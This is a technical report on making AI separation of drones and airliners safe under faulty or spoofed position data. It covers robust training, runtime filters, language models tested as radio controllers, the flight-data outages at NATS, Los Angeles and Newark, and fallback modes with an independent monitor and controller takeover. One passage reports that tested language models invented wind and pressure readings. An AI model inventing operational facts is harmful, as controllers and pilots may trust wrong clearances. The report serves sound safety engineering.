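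Suppose a policy has learned to slow a drone down when the drone ahead is less than 160 metres away. The true gap is 140 metres, but each drone's reported position is off by 15 metres in the direction away from the other, so the reported gap is 170 metres and the drone keeps its speed. The error is small compared with the gap, but it is enough to change the policy's action. A few seconds later, the drones may be in a situation that was rare in training, because with accurate data the policy would have slowed the drone down earlier.

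### Widening the margins

The simplest remedy is to leave more room when the software projects tracks ahead in straight lines to look for conflicts. If *r* is the other aircraft's position relative to one's own, and *v* is one's own velocity minus the other's, the closest approach comes after a time *t* and at a distance *d*:

*t* = (*r* · *v*) / |*v*|², *d* = |*r* − *v**t*|.

The software reports a conflict if *d* is below a set limit and the aircraft will cross that limit within the look-ahead time.

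*Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) calculates how position errors affect this test for drones that must stay at least 50 metres apart. A single check found a conflict exactly at the edge of the look-ahead time less than half the time, but repeated checks did much better. In one example, two drones were due to pass 45 metres apart, and their positions had a stated accuracy of 30 metres. The software missed 0.319% of such conflicts until it was too late with a look-ahead of 5 seconds, 0.089% with 6 seconds and 0.025% with 7 seconds.

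Each extra second adds one more check, which fails about 28% of the time, so it multiplies the chance of a miss by about 0.28. This holds only if the errors are independent from one check to the next. Suppose a constant false offset makes the drones appear to pass 55 metres apart instead of 45, with the same random error on top. Each check then fails 72% of the time, and all five checks fail 19% of the time (0.72⁵), compared with 0.2% (0.28⁵) without the offset. A longer look-ahead therefore protects much less well against a steady bias than against random noise.

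A larger distance limit helps against both, as long as the extra distance covers the error. If two airliners may each be 0.6 NM from their reported positions, which a NIC of 6 allows, a displayed gap of 5 NM may really be 3.8 NM. The software would have to keep them 6.2 NM apart on the display to be sure they were really 5 NM apart. Spacing a stream of aircraft flying at the same speed this way would cut its capacity by 19%. The added distance would also partly count the same error twice, because the separation minimum already allows for some surveillance error. And a spoofed aircraft can report a high NIC, so a margin based on that value may be far too small.

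Rahman and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a manoeuvre. One makes the smallest change needed to clear the limit, and the other pushes the aircraft apart along the line of their closest approach. In simulations with noisy data, pushing them apart prevented more violations, especially when the relative speed was low. The smallest change leaves no margin if the position turns out to be wrong.

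### Training on corrupted observations

Another remedy is to train the policy on bad data in a simulator. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) does this for delivery drones on crossing and merging routes about 10 kilometres long. The drones cruise at 20 metres per second and can only slow down, keep their speed or accelerate. Two drones less than 100 metres apart count as a near collision.

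The training has five parts.

1. The team trains an ordinary policy on accurate data, along with a value network that predicts future reward from the state of the traffic. It then freezes both.
2. A second policy trains on observations that are true with probability 1 − *R* and corrupted with probability *R*. The team raises *R* in stages from 0 to 0.5.
3. A corrupted observation can be wrong by up to 60 metres along each axis, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. The software calculates it as *S* − *κ* sign(∇*V*(*S*)), where *S* is the true state, *κ* holds the error limits and *V* is the frozen value network. The gradient ∇*V* gives the direction in which to change each number to raise the predicted reward. The formula moves each number to its limit in the opposite direction.
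4. The simulator calculates the reward from the true positions, so the policy pays for real near collisions whatever the data showed.
5. The policy also loses points for acting differently on the true and corrupted versions of the same traffic, and for departing from the ordinary policy when the data is accurate.

Both policies performed about equally well on accurate data. The ordinary policy kept near collisions close to zero until about 25% of observations were corrupted, and the robust one until about 35%. With 95% corrupted, the ordinary policy had about 18 near collisions per simulated episode and the robust one about 5. Both penalties in the last step were necessary. Without the penalty that tied the robust policy to the ordinary one, training became unstable and the drones did badly even on accurate data.

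The 35% is how often the data is wrong, not how large the errors are, and the simulator decides separately each second whether to corrupt an observation. The chance of five corrupted observations in a row is therefore only 0.5% (0.35⁵), so the policy almost always gets an accurate observation within seconds. During a slow drift, there are no accurate observations in between. Zongo and colleagues expect a smaller benefit against persistent errors.

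The formula selects the observation with the lowest predicted reward, which would normally make the traffic look more dangerous than it is. A false position that hides a conflict makes the traffic look safer, so the training may do more to teach a policy to ignore false alarms than to handle hidden conflicts.

A policy trained to withstand one kind of error may not withstand another. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) gave a simulated drone a constant position offset while it flew past moving obstacles. Several policies hardened against other disturbances did worse than an ordinary one. The best hardened policy reached the destination within 500 steps in about 20% to 24% of flights, while a policy trained on gradually stronger errors did so in 99% to 100%. These figures include flights in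 which the drone came close to an obstacle. In a separate test with eight obstacles, the gradually trained policy also had fewer conflicts than the policy it started from.

### Two filters that assume the worst

A runtime filter protects a policy that has already been trained. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared two such filters in a similar drone simulation. Here, *R* sets the size of the error instead of its frequency, so the near-collision counts are not comparable with those in the training study. The observation is

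*o* = (1 − *R*)*s* + *Rξ*,

where *s* is the true state and *ξ* is a false one, up to 60 metres away along each axis and 2 metres per second off in speed. The reported position can therefore be wrong by up to 60*R* metres per axis. The simulator chooses errors that hide danger by making gaps look wider and closing aircraft look as if they are separating.

The true *R* is unknown in flight, so the designer picks an assumed value. Both filters use this value to calculate the most dangerous traffic state consistent with the data, in which each pair of drones is closer together and closing faster than reported.

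The action filter then checks the policy's chosen action against a safety rule. For two drones in line, with a gap *d* and a closing speed *c*, the rule uses the margin

*h* = *d*² − 100² − *αdc*,

where *α* is a number of seconds that sets how much weight closing speed gets. An action is allowed if the margin one second later is at least 80% of its present value. If the policy's action fails, the filter substitutes the nearest one that passes.

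The observation filter gives the policy the worst case instead of the reported traffic and applies no rule of its own to the action the policy chooses.

### A reported gap of 150 metres

Suppose one drone follows 150 metres behind another at the same reported speed, and the designer has assumed a degradation of 0.5. Each drone may then be 30 metres from its reported position, so the true gap may be 150 − 30 − 30 = 90 metres, below the 100-metre limit. Each speed may also be off by 1 metre per second, so the rear drone may be closing at 2 metres per second.

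With *α* at 5 seconds, the worst-case margin is 90² − 100² − 5 × 90 × 2 = −2,800. Because it is negative, it must rise to at least −2,240 (80% of −2,800) within a second. Keeping the same speed would lower it to −3,136, while slowing by the permitted 2.57 metres per second would raise it to about −1,540, so the action filter makes the drone slow down. The observation filter shows the policy a shrinking 90-metre gap, and a well-trained policy should also slow down.

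The filters can lead to different actions when the drones are further apart. Suppose the reported gap is 250 metres and the rear drone is closing at 5 metres per second. The worst case is a gap of 190 metres closing at 7 metres per second, which gives a margin of 19,450. If the drone keeps its speed, the margin after one second is 17,084, above the required 15,560, so the action filter allows it. But at 7 metres per second, the worst-case gap would fall to 100 metres in about 13 seconds. A policy that has learned to plan ahead may slow down now if it is given the worst case, but with the action filter it is still given the reported 250 metres.

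### Results of the comparison

The action filter hardly changed the number of near collisions, whatever degradation the designers assumed. The observation filter cut the average from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, which Zongo and Wei report as a 90% reduction. The table shows the observation filter's results with an assumed degradation of 0.7, which allows for errors of 42 metres.

| True degradation | Largest position error per axis | Near collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filter |
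|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

With accurate data, near collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when the filter was on. This is two against eight in 100 episodes, so chance may explain some of the difference. If the difference is real, the filter adds 0.06 near collisions per episode with accurate data and removes 0.17 per episode at a degradation of 0.25, so it breaks even when 0.06/(0.06 + 0.17) = 26% of episodes are degraded to that level. If GNSS is degraded less often than that, running the filter all the time could do more harm than good, and a designer might switch it on only when the surveillance checks suspect interference. The policy would then have no protection from false positions that pass every check.

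The filter also keeps drones further apart. The average minimum distance rose from 250 to 375 metres. This probably means longer flights and less traffic, but Zongo and Wei did not measure either effect.

### When the true error exceeds the assumed bound

With an assumed degradation of 0.1, the filter allows for errors of only 6 metres, and near collisions stayed high once the true degradation reached 0.25, or 15 metres. But in the last row of the table, near collisions were 88% lower with the filter than without it, even though errors were up to 60 metres and the filter allowed for 42. The policy normally keeps well over 100 metres between drones, and this spare distance can absorb part of the error.

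A larger excess uses up that distance. Suppose the filter allows for an error of 30 metres per drone, but each drone is 50 metres closer to the other than reported. At a reported gap of 180 metres, the policy receives a gap of 120 metres, while the true gap is 80. The drones are already too close, and the filter gives no sign of it. The drift of 20 metres per second described earlier would exceed a 30-metre allowance in less than two seconds.

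Assuming the largest possible error can also be unsafe. When the data was accurate, the observation filter with an assumed degradation of 1.0 caused extra near collisions because the policy reacted to conflicts that did not exist.

The published formula for the worst case can also overestimate the smallest possible gap, because it moves each drone by the full allowance along each axis, even if the drones are already almost level on one of them. Suppose the reported gap is 150 metres along the route and 10 metres across it. With an allowance of 30 metres per drone, the formula reduces the gap along the route to 90 metres, but it moves the drones past each other sideways, which widens the gap across it to 50 metres. The formula therefore gives a distance of √(90² + 50²) = 103 metres, just above the limit, although the true gap could be 90. An engineer should stop the sideways movement once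 the drones are level. The worst cases for separate pairs also cannot always occur together. For example, if a drone is between two others and only its own position is wrong, it cannot be closer to both than reported.

### Would the observation filter win with other policies and rules?

Zongo and Wei attribute the result to how far ahead each method plans. The safety rule looks one second ahead, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, so overriding one action can spoil the sequence. Their tests of *α* fit this explanation. Raising *α* from 1 to 20 seconds made the action filter intervene in encounters that the policy would have resolved by itself, and at 20 seconds the drones did worse than with no filter. The observation filter performed about equally well at every setting.

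However, the comparison was between a capable policy and a crude, hand-written rule added afterwards. A rule that predicts the closest approach over the next minute, or one trained together with the policy, might have done much better. The drones also had only three actions, so the filter could make only coarse corrections. The result is a good reason to be wary of one-second rules, but weak evidence against action filters in general.

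The observation filter depends on the quality of the policy. A policy that handles real close encounters badly will probably handle imagined ones badly too, and a very pessimistic traffic picture may look unlike anything in the policy's training. Engineers can prove that the action filter keeps the aircraft within its safety rule, provided that the true error stays within the assumed bound, the motion model is right and at least one action passes, but they have no such proof for the observation filter. A designer could use both filters, showing the policy the worst case and then rejecting any clearance that would still lead to a conflict, but Zongo and Wei did not test this combination.

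### From drones to airliners

The drone results need to be scaled before they can be applied to airliners, which are kept much farther apart. A 60-metre error is 60% of the drones' 100-metre limit but less than 1% of the 5 NM limit for airliners en route. Each airliner's position would have to be wrong by 3 NM for the error to be equally serious. Ordinary GNSS errors are much smaller than that, but the spoofing described earlier can cause larger ones.

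The available actions differ even more. A simulated drone can slow from 20 to 7.5 metres per second, while an airliner at cruising level can often change its speed by only a few per cent. At 480 knots, a 5 per cent change takes 12.5 minutes to create 5 NM of separation. A controller would more often change an aircraft's level or heading, which separates the aircraft much sooner. The drones also choose new actions for themselves every second. A controller's instruction has to reach a pilot by radio, so the software would have to choose clearances that stay safe for much longer if the next message is delayed.

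*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) tested a policy closer to the scale of airliners. The simulated aircraft received radar updates every 12 seconds and had to stay 3 NM apart, though they too could change only speed. The safeguard makes five slightly altered copies of the observed traffic. For each copy, it runs the policy's network five times with random parts switched off and draws an action from the results. It then selects the action drawn for most of the five copies.

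The team trained the policy on one layout of routes and tested it on three others. In dense traffic, the safeguard raised the average number of aircraft that left the sector without a conflict from 22.60 to 26.40, from 18.80 to 29.20 and from 20.87 to 24.40. The best score in any test was 30.00, which suggests 30 aircraft per run. If so, an average of more than five aircraft per run had a conflict in the worst layout, even with the safeguard. In normal traffic, on every layout, at least one version that used only the altered copies or only the switched-off parts did better than the combination.

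These tests measured how well the policy coped with unfamiliar routes and heavier traffic. The surveillance feed was accurate, and the only noise came from the safeguard. Altered copies of the data can show that a decision depends on a small change, but they cannot recover the true position when a report is several miles off, because every copy lies near the same wrong place. Guo and colleagues did not test the policy with faulty surveillance data, which would mean feeding it gaps, drifts and stale reports while scoring it on the true positions.

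### Language models in the controller's seat

A language model could choose clearances and word them. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as controllers, using the 36 transmissions a pilot made on a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. It compared the models' replies with those of the real controllers. It also tried five sets of instructions, from a one-line description of the role to a long list of rules and examples.

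Another language model, GPT-5.5, scored the 25 replies in each test condition that most resembled the real controller's, a selection that favoured the models. On a scale of 1 to 5, these replies averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness.

However, GPT-5.5 may have been too strict. A human expert who rescored 180 replies gave them an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. The expert could see the earlier scores, which may have made the two sets of scores more similar. Both scored correctness much lower than callsigns and brevity. This is dangerous because a listener may trust a wrong clearance that sounds professional.

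The models also had no live traffic picture, so some of the correct replies depended on information they didn't have. The low scores are strong evidence against letting a language model handle radio communication without surveillance and flight data, but they provide much less evidence about a model that has both.

### How early mistakes carry forward

Ghazanfari and colleagues ran every conversation in two ways. In one, the model saw its own earlier replies, as it would in service. In the other, it saw what the real controller had said instead, so an early mistake could not affect later replies.

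The true history helped most with the longest set of instructions, which included a worked example from another flight. With those instructions, it raised the score for matching the real controller's wording and word order from 0.159 to 0.224 on a scale of 0 to 1, and all nine models improved. When given their own history, models tended to answer "Roger" repeatedly. One model did this three times in a row and failed to end radar service and hand the flight to Hayward. Given the true history, it named the right facility and frequency.

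Averaged over all five sets of instructions, though, the improvement was only 0.010, which could be chance. The true history also contained real wind and pressure readings, and the models started giving such readings too but made up the values, so their score for avoiding invented details fell from 2.9 to 2.4. A correct history can therefore stop a model from repeating its mistakes, but it does not supply the facts for the next clearance.

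Mistakes that carry forward can cause many more wrong replies. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of making a new mistake in each of 36 replies. If each mistake affects only one reply, the average conversation contains 0.72 wrong replies. If a mistake also makes every later reply wrong, the average is 10.7. If a check repairs 90% of mistakes before the next reply, the average falls to about 0.8.

The pilot's words were fixed in the test, so the pilot never questioned a wrong instruction. A real pilot might have, which could have corrected some mistakes early. But a pilot who complies can make a mistake harder to undo. For example, if the software wrongly places Norwind 412 at flight level 240 and clears another flight to 230, the second clearance may be unsafe even though it follows logically from the first mistake.

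Software that issues clearances should therefore not rely on its own transcript as a record of the traffic. Before each transmission, it should reread the cleared levels from the flight data and confirm them with the readback and track checks. If these don't match for a flight, the software should treat every level that flight might occupy as taken, as it would after a doubtful readback.

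## Keeping the service safe when flight data is malformed or a feed is lost

Rereading the flight data before each transmission helps only if the data is correct and still arriving. On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the UK's automatic flight plan processing for almost six hours, although the airline had filed it correctly. An AI that relies on flight data has to cope with one bad item among thousands of good ones and with the sudden loss of a whole feed.

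### Checks on a flight plan or notice

Flight data reaches a centre as messages, which include flight plans, changes to those plans, and notices of temporary conditions such as a closed runway. A format check first rejects messages with missing fields or impossible values, such as a departure time of 25:10, but it can't detect a well-formed message that is wrong.

The next check tests whether the fields make sense together. The aircraft type should be capable of the requested speed and level, successive waypoints should be a plausible distance apart, and the aircraft should enter the airspace before it leaves. Waypoint names are a known source of error because two places can share one. The software should attach coordinates to each waypoint when it first reads the plan, and from then on compare coordinates instead of names.

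Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice. Applying it a second time should change nothing, which is true of "set the requested level to 340" but not of "raise the requested level by 2,000 feet". Two flight plans can also have the same callsign, for example when yesterday's Norwind 412 is so late that today's plan is already in the system. The software should identify a flight by its callsign, departure airport and scheduled departure time together.

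Each value needs its own timestamp, since one record may hold a level from two minutes ago and a route from three hours ago. Notices need start and end times, or the software will keep avoiding a runway that reopened at noon. If the second change to a plan arrives before the first, the older one must not overwrite the newer one.

Finally, the software compares the message with the data it already holds. If a notice closes a runway but tracks show aircraft landing on it, either the notice or the software's reading of it is probably wrong. A real route change will also differ from the old record, so the software should not reject a message just because the two disagree. It should keep both values, and ask a person if the difference would change a clearance.

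When a message fails a check, designers can have the software set it aside and continue with the others, or stop until someone has found the cause.

### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK, used software called FPRSA-R to extract the UK part of each flight plan for its controllers. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), a panel's report for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, explains how a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris Orly stopped the software.

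The plan complied with ICAO's rules. EUROCONTROL's central system converted it to a European format and added waypoints, as it does for every flight. FPRSA-R then looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, APSOV. For the exit, it checked the waypoints SITET and ETRAT but rejected both because the airline's original plan did not include them.

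The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. FPRSA-R matched the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave the UK long before entering it. It treated this impossible result as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.

The backup took over at once, received the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both systems were out of action about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

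| Time | What happened | Limit on UK flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop; staff begin entering data by hand | None |
| 08:59 | On-site engineers try restarting the software | None |
| 10:45 | EUROCONTROL announces traffic limits | None yet |
| 11:00 | Limits take effect | 360 |
| 11:47 | A specialist engineer reaches the site | 360 |
| 12:30 | Second reduction | 60 |
| 12:32 | Stored flight data runs out | 60 |
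| 12:39 | The manufacturer joins the investigation | 60 |
| 13:00 | Third reduction | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits | Rising |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last limit | None |

Controllers still had radar, radio and four hours of stored flight data. But the stored data went out of date as flights changed their times, routes and levels. Staff at seven terminals could enter about 60 plans an hour, whereas the software processed 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. They prioritised updates for flights already in the air.

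Restarting the equipment did not help. The message switch that fed FPRSA-R removed a plan from its queue only after FPRSA-R acknowledged it, and FPRSA-R shut down before acknowledging this one. The switch therefore sent the same plan again whenever the connection returned. Engineers had set up a queue to hold back new messages, but didn't realise that this plan was waiting in another queue.

NATS called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours into the failure. Frequentis Comsoft understood how the two systems interacted and began isolating the message about 20 minutes after it joined. The specialist engineer's journey took about an hour and a half, but NATS calculates that without it, the same sequence of steps would still not have produced a likely solution until 11:23, when the traffic limits were already in force. Calling the manufacturer while the engineer was driving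 would probably have saved more time.

The review found no safety incidents as a direct result. It estimates that more than 700,000 people were affected and that the total cost was likely £75 million to £100 million.

### What NATS changed, and what an earlier version could do

NATS first added filters to the message switch to block plans with the same combination of features. On the night of 18 September it installed a permanent fix in FPRSA-R. NATS's original design document had described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but Frequentis Comsoft left that logic out of the code. With it, FPRSA-R would have ignored any matching waypoint that came before the UK entry point.

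Both companies argued that nobody could reasonably have predicted this plan. By NATS's count, the failure required a plan with six features at once, and FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without receiving such a plan. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five years without a failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three failures every five years. The designers also needed the software to keep running after any plan it could not process, which did not require predicting the exact combination.

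According to an addendum to the review, NATS found in tests in June 2024 that the first version of the software, from 2018, would have detected that the result was nonsense, passed the plan to staff and continued with the others. Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked that check. NATS had not known that the check existed. The CAA audited neither version before it entered service, partly because it judged the safety risk to be low.

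### Two copies of the same software

The primary and backup systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, which protect against a broken component, a fire or a cut cable. That separation could not prevent this common-cause failure. Both systems ran the same software and received the same flight plan, so an input that stopped one was certain to stop the other.

The panel recommended that NATS review its policy on using different software in primary and backup systems. NATS already uses different software for its most safety-critical functions, such as radio and radar, but told the panel that building, integrating and approving a second version is expensive. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of another provider that used different primary and backup software for flight plans.

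A cheaper remedy is to keep the suspect message from the backup. The primary records which message it is processing, and if it fails, the backup starts with the next one. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the design should have prevented data that had already stopped the primary from reaching the backup. The backup could also be much simpler than the primary. For flight plans, it might pass on only the callsign, aircraft type, level and estimated time of entry, and leave a person to work out the route.

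Two copies of a speech model will make the same errors transcribing the same noisy recording, and two models with different designs may still share errors if they were trained on the same data. A useful backup for an AI that chooses clearances might therefore be a conventional conflict alert with its own connection to the radar.

### When to set an item aside and when to stop

Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that FPRSA-R could not set a plan aside because no message may go missing. Later messages amend earlier ones, so losing the first can corrupt the rest. NATS added that the software could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many. NATS still considers the stop justified. The panel disagreed and concluded that the design should have isolated the plan.

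The panel has the better argument, provided the software moves every message about the affected flight into a separate queue, in order, and alerts staff. That way, no message is lost. The aircraft still exists, so the AI must keep its callsign on the speech recognition list, count it in traffic forecasts and show controllers that its data is missing. Someone then has to enter the missing details before the aircraft arrives.

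Counting rejected plans deals with NATS's other objection. Suppose staff normally have to correct 0.5% of plans, and the software handles 800 an hour in blocks of 100. Stopping after five rejections in a block would halt processing needlessly about once a month. Raising the limit to seven would reduce that to about once in 17 years, if the rejections are independent. If a widespread fault made a fifth of all plans fail, the software would reach seven rejections after about 35 plans, which would take less than three minutes.

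The software also needs a limit on retries. If it fails twice on the same message, it should set the message aside automatically, which would have broken the loop that NATS's engineers faced.

Some faults justify an immediate stop. If the map of waypoints is corrupt, the software may accept every plan but get every route slightly wrong, so a count of rejections will not detect the fault. The software can test for it by regularly processing a few test plans and comparing the results with stored correct ones.

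### Los Angeles, 2014: a plan that used up the memory

On 30 April 2014, a flight plan for a U-2, a military reconnaissance aircraft that flies at about 60,000 feet, disabled the computer system at the Los Angeles en-route centre. Accounts of the cause differ in detail. According to the FAA statement in *Dragon Lady stopped traffic*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, the software treated the flight as a low-altitude one and tried to calculate a very large number of routings to keep it clear of other traffic. This used up much of the memory and interrupted other flight processing.

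In an account published by Carrier Management (2014), unnamed insiders said that the flight plan was unusually complex, entered the centre's airspace several times, and gave no altitude. A controller entered 60,000 feet, but the software considered every altitude from the ground up. The plan then exceeded the limit on data for one aircraft, and the system restarted repeatedly. An early press report, AIN's *Was U-2 Behind L.A. Center Computer Glitch?* (2014), describes the primary and backup computers as failing at the same time.

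The president of the local controllers' union said the outage lasted 46 minutes. Controllers used a separate backup system to see aircraft, and paper slips and telephones to pass details to other centres. Airlines cancelled more than two dozen flights, and more than 200 were delayed. The FAA then required every flight plan to include an altitude and increased the failed system's memory.

FPRSA-R stopped on purpose after calculating an impossible route, whereas the Los Angeles system ran out of capacity while processing the plan. Checking the result would not have helped in Los Angeles, because the software never produced one. The remedy there is to limit the processing each item can use. If a normal plan takes a tenth of a second, the software can set aside any plan that takes more than two seconds. The insiders' account suggests that a limit of this kind existed, but that exceeding it stopped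 the whole system instead of just the one plan. Extra memory makes another overload less likely, but an overload would still stop the whole system.

The case also supports keeping the display of aircraft separate from the processing of flight plans. The Los Angeles controllers lost information about where flights were going, but they could still see where the flights were because the backup display worked.

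### Newark, 2025: radar and radio lost together

Controllers in Philadelphia handle the approaches to Newark, one of New York's main airports. On 28 April 2025, a burnt copper wire cut off their radar and radio for 90 seconds, according to AIN (2025). On 9 May, the primary and redundant communication links both failed. Flying's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace* reports that this outage also lasted 90 seconds.

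The FAA had moved this work from New York to Philadelphia in July 2024 because the New York facility was understaffed, but the new location still depended on a telecommunications feed from New York. The FAA (2025) responded with a temporary backup, new fibre-optic connections and plans for a data hub in Philadelphia that would not need the feed. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that the agency also ordered cuts in Newark flights in May 2025.

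No check on incoming data could have helped, because the data had stopped. An AI in the same building would have lost its aircraft tracks and its contact with pilots when the controllers did. In 90 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than 6 NM, twice the usual separation minimum around airports.

Software that issues clearances should therefore prefer ones that stay safe if no further message gets through. A descent to a level 1,000 feet above other traffic stays safe if the radio fails, unlike a heading that crosses another flight's path and is safe only if the pilot receives a turn a minute later. Approach controllers often need such headings to line aircraft up for landing, so the software cannot avoid them altogether. It can, however, limit how many aircraft are waiting for an essential turn at once and tell pilots the next step in advance.

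### Fallback modes

A fallback mode defines in advance what the AI may still do after a failure. The table lists five suggested modes for an AI that can issue clearances, ordered by how much the AI loses.

| Mode | Trigger | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs sound | Every feed is current, and independent sources agree | Everything its approval allows |
| One source missing | A sensor or flight data feed stops, but another independent source still covers the same aircraft | The same functions, with the missing source marked as unknown and fewer aircraft in the sector |
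| Voice unreliable | Too many transmissions need repeating, or the software is unsure of too many meanings | Watch tracks, warn of conflicts and suggest clearances on screen; a controller does the talking |
| Surveillance unreliable | Sources disagree about several aircraft, or only an unverified source remains | Transcribe speech, flag doubtful readbacks and list the levels already assigned; no clearances, and no statement that airspace is free |
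| AI withdrawn | Voice and surveillance are both unreliable, the AI itself is faulty, or a controller switches it off | Record data for engineers; nothing that reaches pilots or changes flight data |

A failure does not have to pass through these modes in order. The Newark outage would have required a jump from the first mode to the last. The voice mode also depends on where the problem lies. If the AI cannot understand speech on a clear channel, a controller can take over the radio. If nobody can understand the channel, the controller needs another frequency or a data link.

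A separate, simple monitor should choose the mode, because an AI with an internal fault may report that it is working well, and one that loses surveillance data may just detect fewer aircraft. The monitor needs only time stamps, error counts and the results of the cross-checks between sensors. A controller should be able to choose a more restrictive mode at any time, without giving a reason.

### Old data, wider spacing and less traffic

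Every value on the controller's display should show its age once it is overdue for an update. A symbol might change shape after one missed radar report and, after two, show the value's age in seconds. The AI needs these ages in its input too, along with an age limit beyond which it treats a value as unknown. One time stamp for a whole record is not enough, because a plan in NATS's stored data could still have the right callsign and aircraft type at noon but an entry time that had been wrong since nine.

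Spacing has to grow with the age of a position. An aircraft that starts a turn just after its last report can move away from its predicted path by about

½*at*²,

where *a* is its sideways acceleration and *t* the time since the report. Banking at 30 degrees gives an acceleration of 5.7 metres per second squared. After 24 seconds, or two missed turns of a long-range radar, the aircraft could be 1,630 metres (0.88 NM) from its predicted position. If two aircraft have both been silent for that long, the display has to show 6.8 NM between them to guarantee 5 NM. On a busy route, this would reduce capacity by about a quarter.

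If surveillance fails completely, controllers have to rely on pilots' position reports and keep aircraft apart by level or by time. One standard interval for aircraft at the same level is ten minutes, which is 80 NM at 480 knots. The sector can then accept only a small fraction of its normal traffic.

Limits on departures take time to reduce traffic because they do not affect aircraft already in the air. The latest time to announce them is

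announcement = time when capacity falls − notice period − flight time to the sector.

In the UK, the stored data was due to run out at 12:32. With 15 minutes' notice and flights of up to an hour and a half, the formula gives an announcement time of 10:47, and the actual announcement came at 10:45. Longer flights would have needed an earlier announcement, and the UK limits did not apply to departures from outside Europe. During the failure, NATS staff disagreed about how much time the stored data gave them. Some expected limits only near the end of the four hours, while those planning the traffic knew that hand entry would fall behind much sooner.

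Airlines and airports told the panel that they wanted warning of a possible problem even if engineers then fixed it quickly. NATS worried that early warnings might cause more disruption than they prevented. A graded message, such as "flight data fault, limits possible from 11:00, next update at 10:00", could meet both concerns.

### Returning to normal without switching back and forth

Both flight-plan failures included a damaging loop. In Los Angeles the system kept restarting, and in the UK every reconnection brought back the flight plan that had stopped the system. An AI that regains and loses its authority every few minutes would be worse for controllers than one that stays off, because they would have to keep checking who was responsible for what.

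With a single threshold, the AI can repeatedly lose and regain authority. Suppose the monitor withdraws the AI's authority when more than 5% of surveillance reports fail their checks in a minute, and restores it when the share falls back to 5%. If there are 200 reports a minute and the true failure rate is 5%, the mode will change nearly 30 times an hour by chance alone.

The condition for return should therefore be much stricter than the condition for leaving. If the monitor requires that no more than 1% of reports fail in each of ten consecutive minutes, the same feed has only a 0.2% chance of meeting the standard in any one minute, and practically no chance of meeting it ten times in a row. After a second failure on the same day, an engineer should have to approve the return, however good the figures look.

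The AI also has to catch up on what happened while it was off. Controllers may have given clearances by voice that nobody entered into the system, so the software should rebuild its record from the flight data, current tracks and selected levels, then ask a controller to confirm any flight on which these sources conflict. It can run for a while without authority, making suggestions that the controller can compare with the clearances actually given.

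NATS restored its service in stages. It processed a batch of test plans at 13:26, ran further tests for an hour, resumed automatic processing and waited almost another hour before easing the limits. Only one of the two servers held a database that both needed, so that server had to be started first. A provider should practise restarting its equipment from cold, because written instructions can omit such dependencies.

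### Handing traffic back to controllers

The last fallback mode works only if people can do the AI's work. In the UK failure, manual entry reached about 8% of the software's busy-hour rate. NATS estimated it would need roughly 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to reach 80% during the seven busiest months, and said entering so much by hand would create too many errors. The panel accepted that hiring them was not worthwhile. People kept the service safe only because NATS cut traffic to what they could handle, and the stored data gave it more than two hours to start doing so.

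If an AI that separates aircraft failed, the controller would have far less time to respond. Suppose the AI handles 30 aircraft in a sector that each takes 15 minutes to cross, while a controller can manage 15. If no more aircraft enter after the failure, the number falls to 15 in seven and a half minutes. If one aircraft a minute still enters, the most the controller could normally handle, the drop takes 15 minutes. Until then, the controller, who has only just taken over, has too much traffic.

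The AI should not handle more traffic than the available controllers can take over at short notice. Splitting the sector between two controllers would help if both were already at their desks, although they would have to coordinate flights that cross from one part to the other. An AI that is losing one input but still works could also stop accepting new aircraft before it hands over the ones it already has.

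None of the three failures shows how long a controller would need to understand the traffic situation after an AI had been in charge. In all three, controllers were separating the traffic themselves when the equipment failed, so they knew which clearances they had given. A controller taking over from an AI would have to learn where each aircraft was, what it had been told to do and which pairs would soon come into conflict.

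The AI can still be designed around a takeover time. If a controller needs two minutes to understand the traffic, 20 seconds to give an instruction and have it read back, and a minute for the aircraft to respond, the AI must keep every pair of aircraft free of conflict for at least 200 seconds without further instructions. Two airliners approaching head-on, each at 480 knots, would close 53 NM in that time. Both figures depend heavily on the two minutes, which is an assumption.

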